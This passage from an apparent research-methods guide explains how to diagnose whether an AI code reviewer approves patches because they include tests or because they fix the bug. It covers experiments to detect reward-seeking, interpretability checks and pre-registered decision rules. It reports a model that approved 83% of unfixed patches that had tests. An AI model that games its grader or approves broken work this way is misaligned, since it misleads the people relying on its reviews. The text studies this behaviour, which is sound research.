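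To test for reward-seeking, the researchers could give one copy of the model the belief that the grader wants tests and users don't, and give a second copy the reverse belief. If the effect of tests were much larger in the first copy, that would suggest reward-seeking. A larger effect in the second would suggest that the model follows users. If the effect stayed near 66 points in both, the reliance on tests would be more like a habit, provided that the copies had absorbed the new beliefs. An effect of 75 points in one copy and 55 in the other would suggest a habit that the model's beliefs about reward can strengthen or weaken.

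Both features affect the first model's approvals. The researchers can investigate this without new data by sorting the bugs from easy to hard, based on how confidently the model recognised the fix when asked directly. If its approvals depend on the fix for easy bugs and on the tests for hard ones, the model falls back on tests when it is unsure, and a more capable model might do so less. If the balance between the two features is the same for easy and hard bugs, greater ability alone probably won't reduce the reliance on tests.

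### Looking inside the model

Researchers can sometimes check a behavioural diagnosis against a network's internal workings. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* with 270 small networks that learned to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and another accepts it if the brackets are properly nested. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so either rule would classify them all correctly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings.

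The distinguishing trials were strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested. Some networks accepted these strings, following the counting rule, and others rejected them. A few one-layer networks followed a third rule and classified a string by its first bracket.

Li and colleagues then examined the networks' attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the input a network draws on. Some heads distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, the information needed to check nesting. Networks that had such heads on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the distinguishing trials, so the researchers could predict how a network would treat unseen strings by examining its heads.

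However, a component can predict that a network will follow a rule without being the part that carries it out. When the researchers forced all the heads to attend equally to every earlier position, networks with one kind of nesting-related head followed the nesting rule less often, as expected. Networks with another kind followed it more often, so those heads had been making the networks less likely to follow the rule, even though they predicted it. The same change lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, so a test on ordinary strings would have missed most of its effect.

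For the code reviewer, researchers could train a simple classifier to read from the model's internal activity whether a patch fixes the bug. Success would support the capability control, but as *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) points out, a network doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can read from it. A stronger check would copy the internal signal for "no tests" from the model's review of one patch into its review of the matching patch with tests. If approval of unfixed patches with tests fell from 83% towards 5%, the signal would help explain the approvals. If approval didn't change, that would be weak evidence against the diagnosis, because other parts of the network could compensate.

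### Decision rules and the verdict

Researchers should write down their decision rule before they see the results. Here, they might conclude that the model relies on a feature if the whole 95% interval for the feature's average effect lies above 10 points, and that it doesn't if the whole interval lies between −10 and 10. Any other result would leave the question open. This rule prevents them from treating a small, imprecise test as proof that a feature doesn't matter.

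Shen and colleagues registered a similar rule for part of their study. They would consider medium effort about as good as high effort if the upper end of the interval put its rate of accepting wrong patches at most 15 points higher. For Claude Opus 5.5 the upper end was 10.8 points, so medium effort met the rule. They applied the same rule to Sonnet 5.5 without registering it, and the upper end was 23.4 points, so that result was inconclusive.

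The researchers should also fix the number of bugs at the start or plan any extension in advance, because adding bugs until a result becomes significant produces too many false positives. Shen and colleagues paid about 9 cents per review for Opus at medium effort, so 800 reviews would cost about $76.

Training runs usually cost far more, and the number the company needs depends on what it is deciding. If it is only deciding whether to let this reviewer approve patches by itself, it can stop after the first model, which approved 83% of unfixed patches that had tests. To estimate the training method's average effect to within 10 points, it would need about 30 runs if they varied as much as the first five.

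The researchers should report all four approval rates, the result of every run, the decision rule, and any departures from it. They should also publish the exact prompts, the model version, the number of bugs and projects, how many times they asked about each patch, and how they counted answers that were neither an approval nor a rejection.

By the rule above, the first model relies on both features, but more on tests, by 42 points, with an interval of about 32 to 52. It can usually recognise a fix when asked, and the length of the patch explains little. The same training produced two other models that relied mainly on tests and two that relied mainly on the fix, so the training doesn't reliably produce either outcome.

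The company should not let the first model approve patches alone. It could train the model on more patches where the fix and the tests conflict, then repeat the test with new bugs and unfamiliar kinds of review. After Mishra and colleagues trained their biased model for 200 more steps with the right answers in varied positions, it still chose the harmful career 70% of the time when that career was option A.
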